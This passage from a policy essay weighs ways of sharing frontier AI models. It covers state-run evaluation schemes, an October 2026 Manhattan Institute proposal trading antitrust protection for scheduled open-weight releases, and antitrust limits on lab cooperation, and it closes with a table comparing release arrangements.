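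The scheme is harder to run when the state is the developer. A government institute would have no stake in a company's model, but if a ministry built the model, the institute would be judging colleagues' work and might feel pressure to approve it before an election or to fail it because the army wanted to keep it. The security agencies that helped set the tests might also be the model's main users. Britain's and America's institutes have already tested Kimi K3 together, and a foreign institute could check a state model in the same way if the state were willing to show it to another government.

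Officials would also decide who counted as a credentialed researcher, and they could turn away critics. A university body would judge more fairly. A company that didn't publish a model would usually want to sell access to it, but a ministry could put its model in the top tier and leave it there indefinitely. A state scheme would therefore need a written reason for each refusal and a date for testing the model again, neither of which the paper sets out.

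### Antitrust protection in return for open models

Under the Manhattan Institute's October 2026 proposal, by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, Congress would give frontier laboratories protection from antitrust law so that they could cooperate with competitors on security. In return, laboratories that claimed the protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. Manhattan Institute's *New Policy Memo* describes the releases as an obligation, but it would not apply to laboratories that did not claim the protection.

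The Sherman Act forbids agreements between companies that restrain trade. According to Just Security, employees of leading laboratories often say their lawyers' antitrust worries are a central reason the laboratories don't cooperate more. The laboratories want to share what they know about Chinese theft and distillation. Lawfare also lists proposed agreements to pause development if a model crosses a safety threshold, which look much more like competitors agreeing to limit output than sharing information does.

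Laboratories would accept the trade only if they valued the antitrust protection more than what they would have to publish. Current and former officials have questioned whether they need it. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, said the law already allows legitimate cooperation on safety. A 2014 policy statement also reassures companies that share technical information about cyber threats, but it does not settle whether they may coordinate the pace of development or release dates. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds only partial protection in existing statutes. Laboratories would therefore probably give up much more for the right to slow down together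 than for the right to exchange warnings.

The laboratories would have to publish models that are good enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to pass the evaluation, and too weak to threaten the laboratories' own products. The institute thinks such models exist but says the range is narrow. On July 2026 scores, with a closed model at 60, the range ran from 51 to 60 while GLM-5.2 was the best open model, and from 57 to 60 after Kimi K3 overtook it. If American laboratories used their new protection to slow down while Chinese developers carried on, the range could disappear.

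A state would have little use for the same bargain, because American antitrust law does not generally apply to the federal government. It would make more sense for a state's contractors. Several rival companies building one national model together would have a stronger reason to want antitrust protection than they do now, and the government could ask for scheduled releases in return. Elsewhere, money or computing power would be a better offer. The Centre for Future Generations suggests favouring applicants with open approaches when the EU allocates time on its public AI computers.

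Enforcement would be harder as well. A company that missed a release could lose its antitrust protection, but a ministry that missed one would answer only to the legislature. The legislature could fund the programme in instalments and withhold money for the next model until the ministry had published the last one or publicly explained why that model failed its evaluation. That might work if the programme were one of several, but a legislature that considered it essential to national defence would be unlikely to stop funding it over a late release.

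### How the arrangements compare

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue in *Untangling AI Openness* (2026) that opening any component of an AI system serves some goals and undermines others. Ways of sharing a model involve similar trade-offs. The table assumes a frontier model. "Independent use" means running and altering the model without anyone's permission.

| Arrangement | Independent use | Outside scrutiny | Prevention of misuse | Preservation of a lead |
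|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Full, but only after rivals catch up | Full, but late | Good, if rivals have matched every dangerous ability | Complete under a strict matching rule |
| Reduced version | Full, for the weaker model | Partial; findings may not apply to the best model | Depends on what the developer removed | Good |
| Copies for vetted holders | Only for the holders | Good, if officials admit critics | Good until a leak | Good until a leak, though allies share it |
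| Public service | None | Limited to what the operator allows | Good while safeguards hold | Fairly good; rivals can distil outputs |
| Release after evaluation | Full if the model passes | Full if it passes; otherwise evaluators only | As good as the tests | None if it passes |

Evaluation does the least to protect a lead, because it measures how dangerous a model is. A harmless model could still be the best in the world at designing cheap batteries, and a government that wanted the profits would need a reason other than safety to withhold it.

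A state could combine several of these arrangements by opening a public service at launch, giving copies to a few independent laboratories, and publishing the weights once open rivals had matched each dangerous ability. Citizens could use the model straight away, and experts could check it. But nobody outside the approved group could run a frontier model independently until a rival had published one just as capable. A foreign government or company that wanted that independence would probably build on the rival's model and have little reason to switch when the state published its weights.
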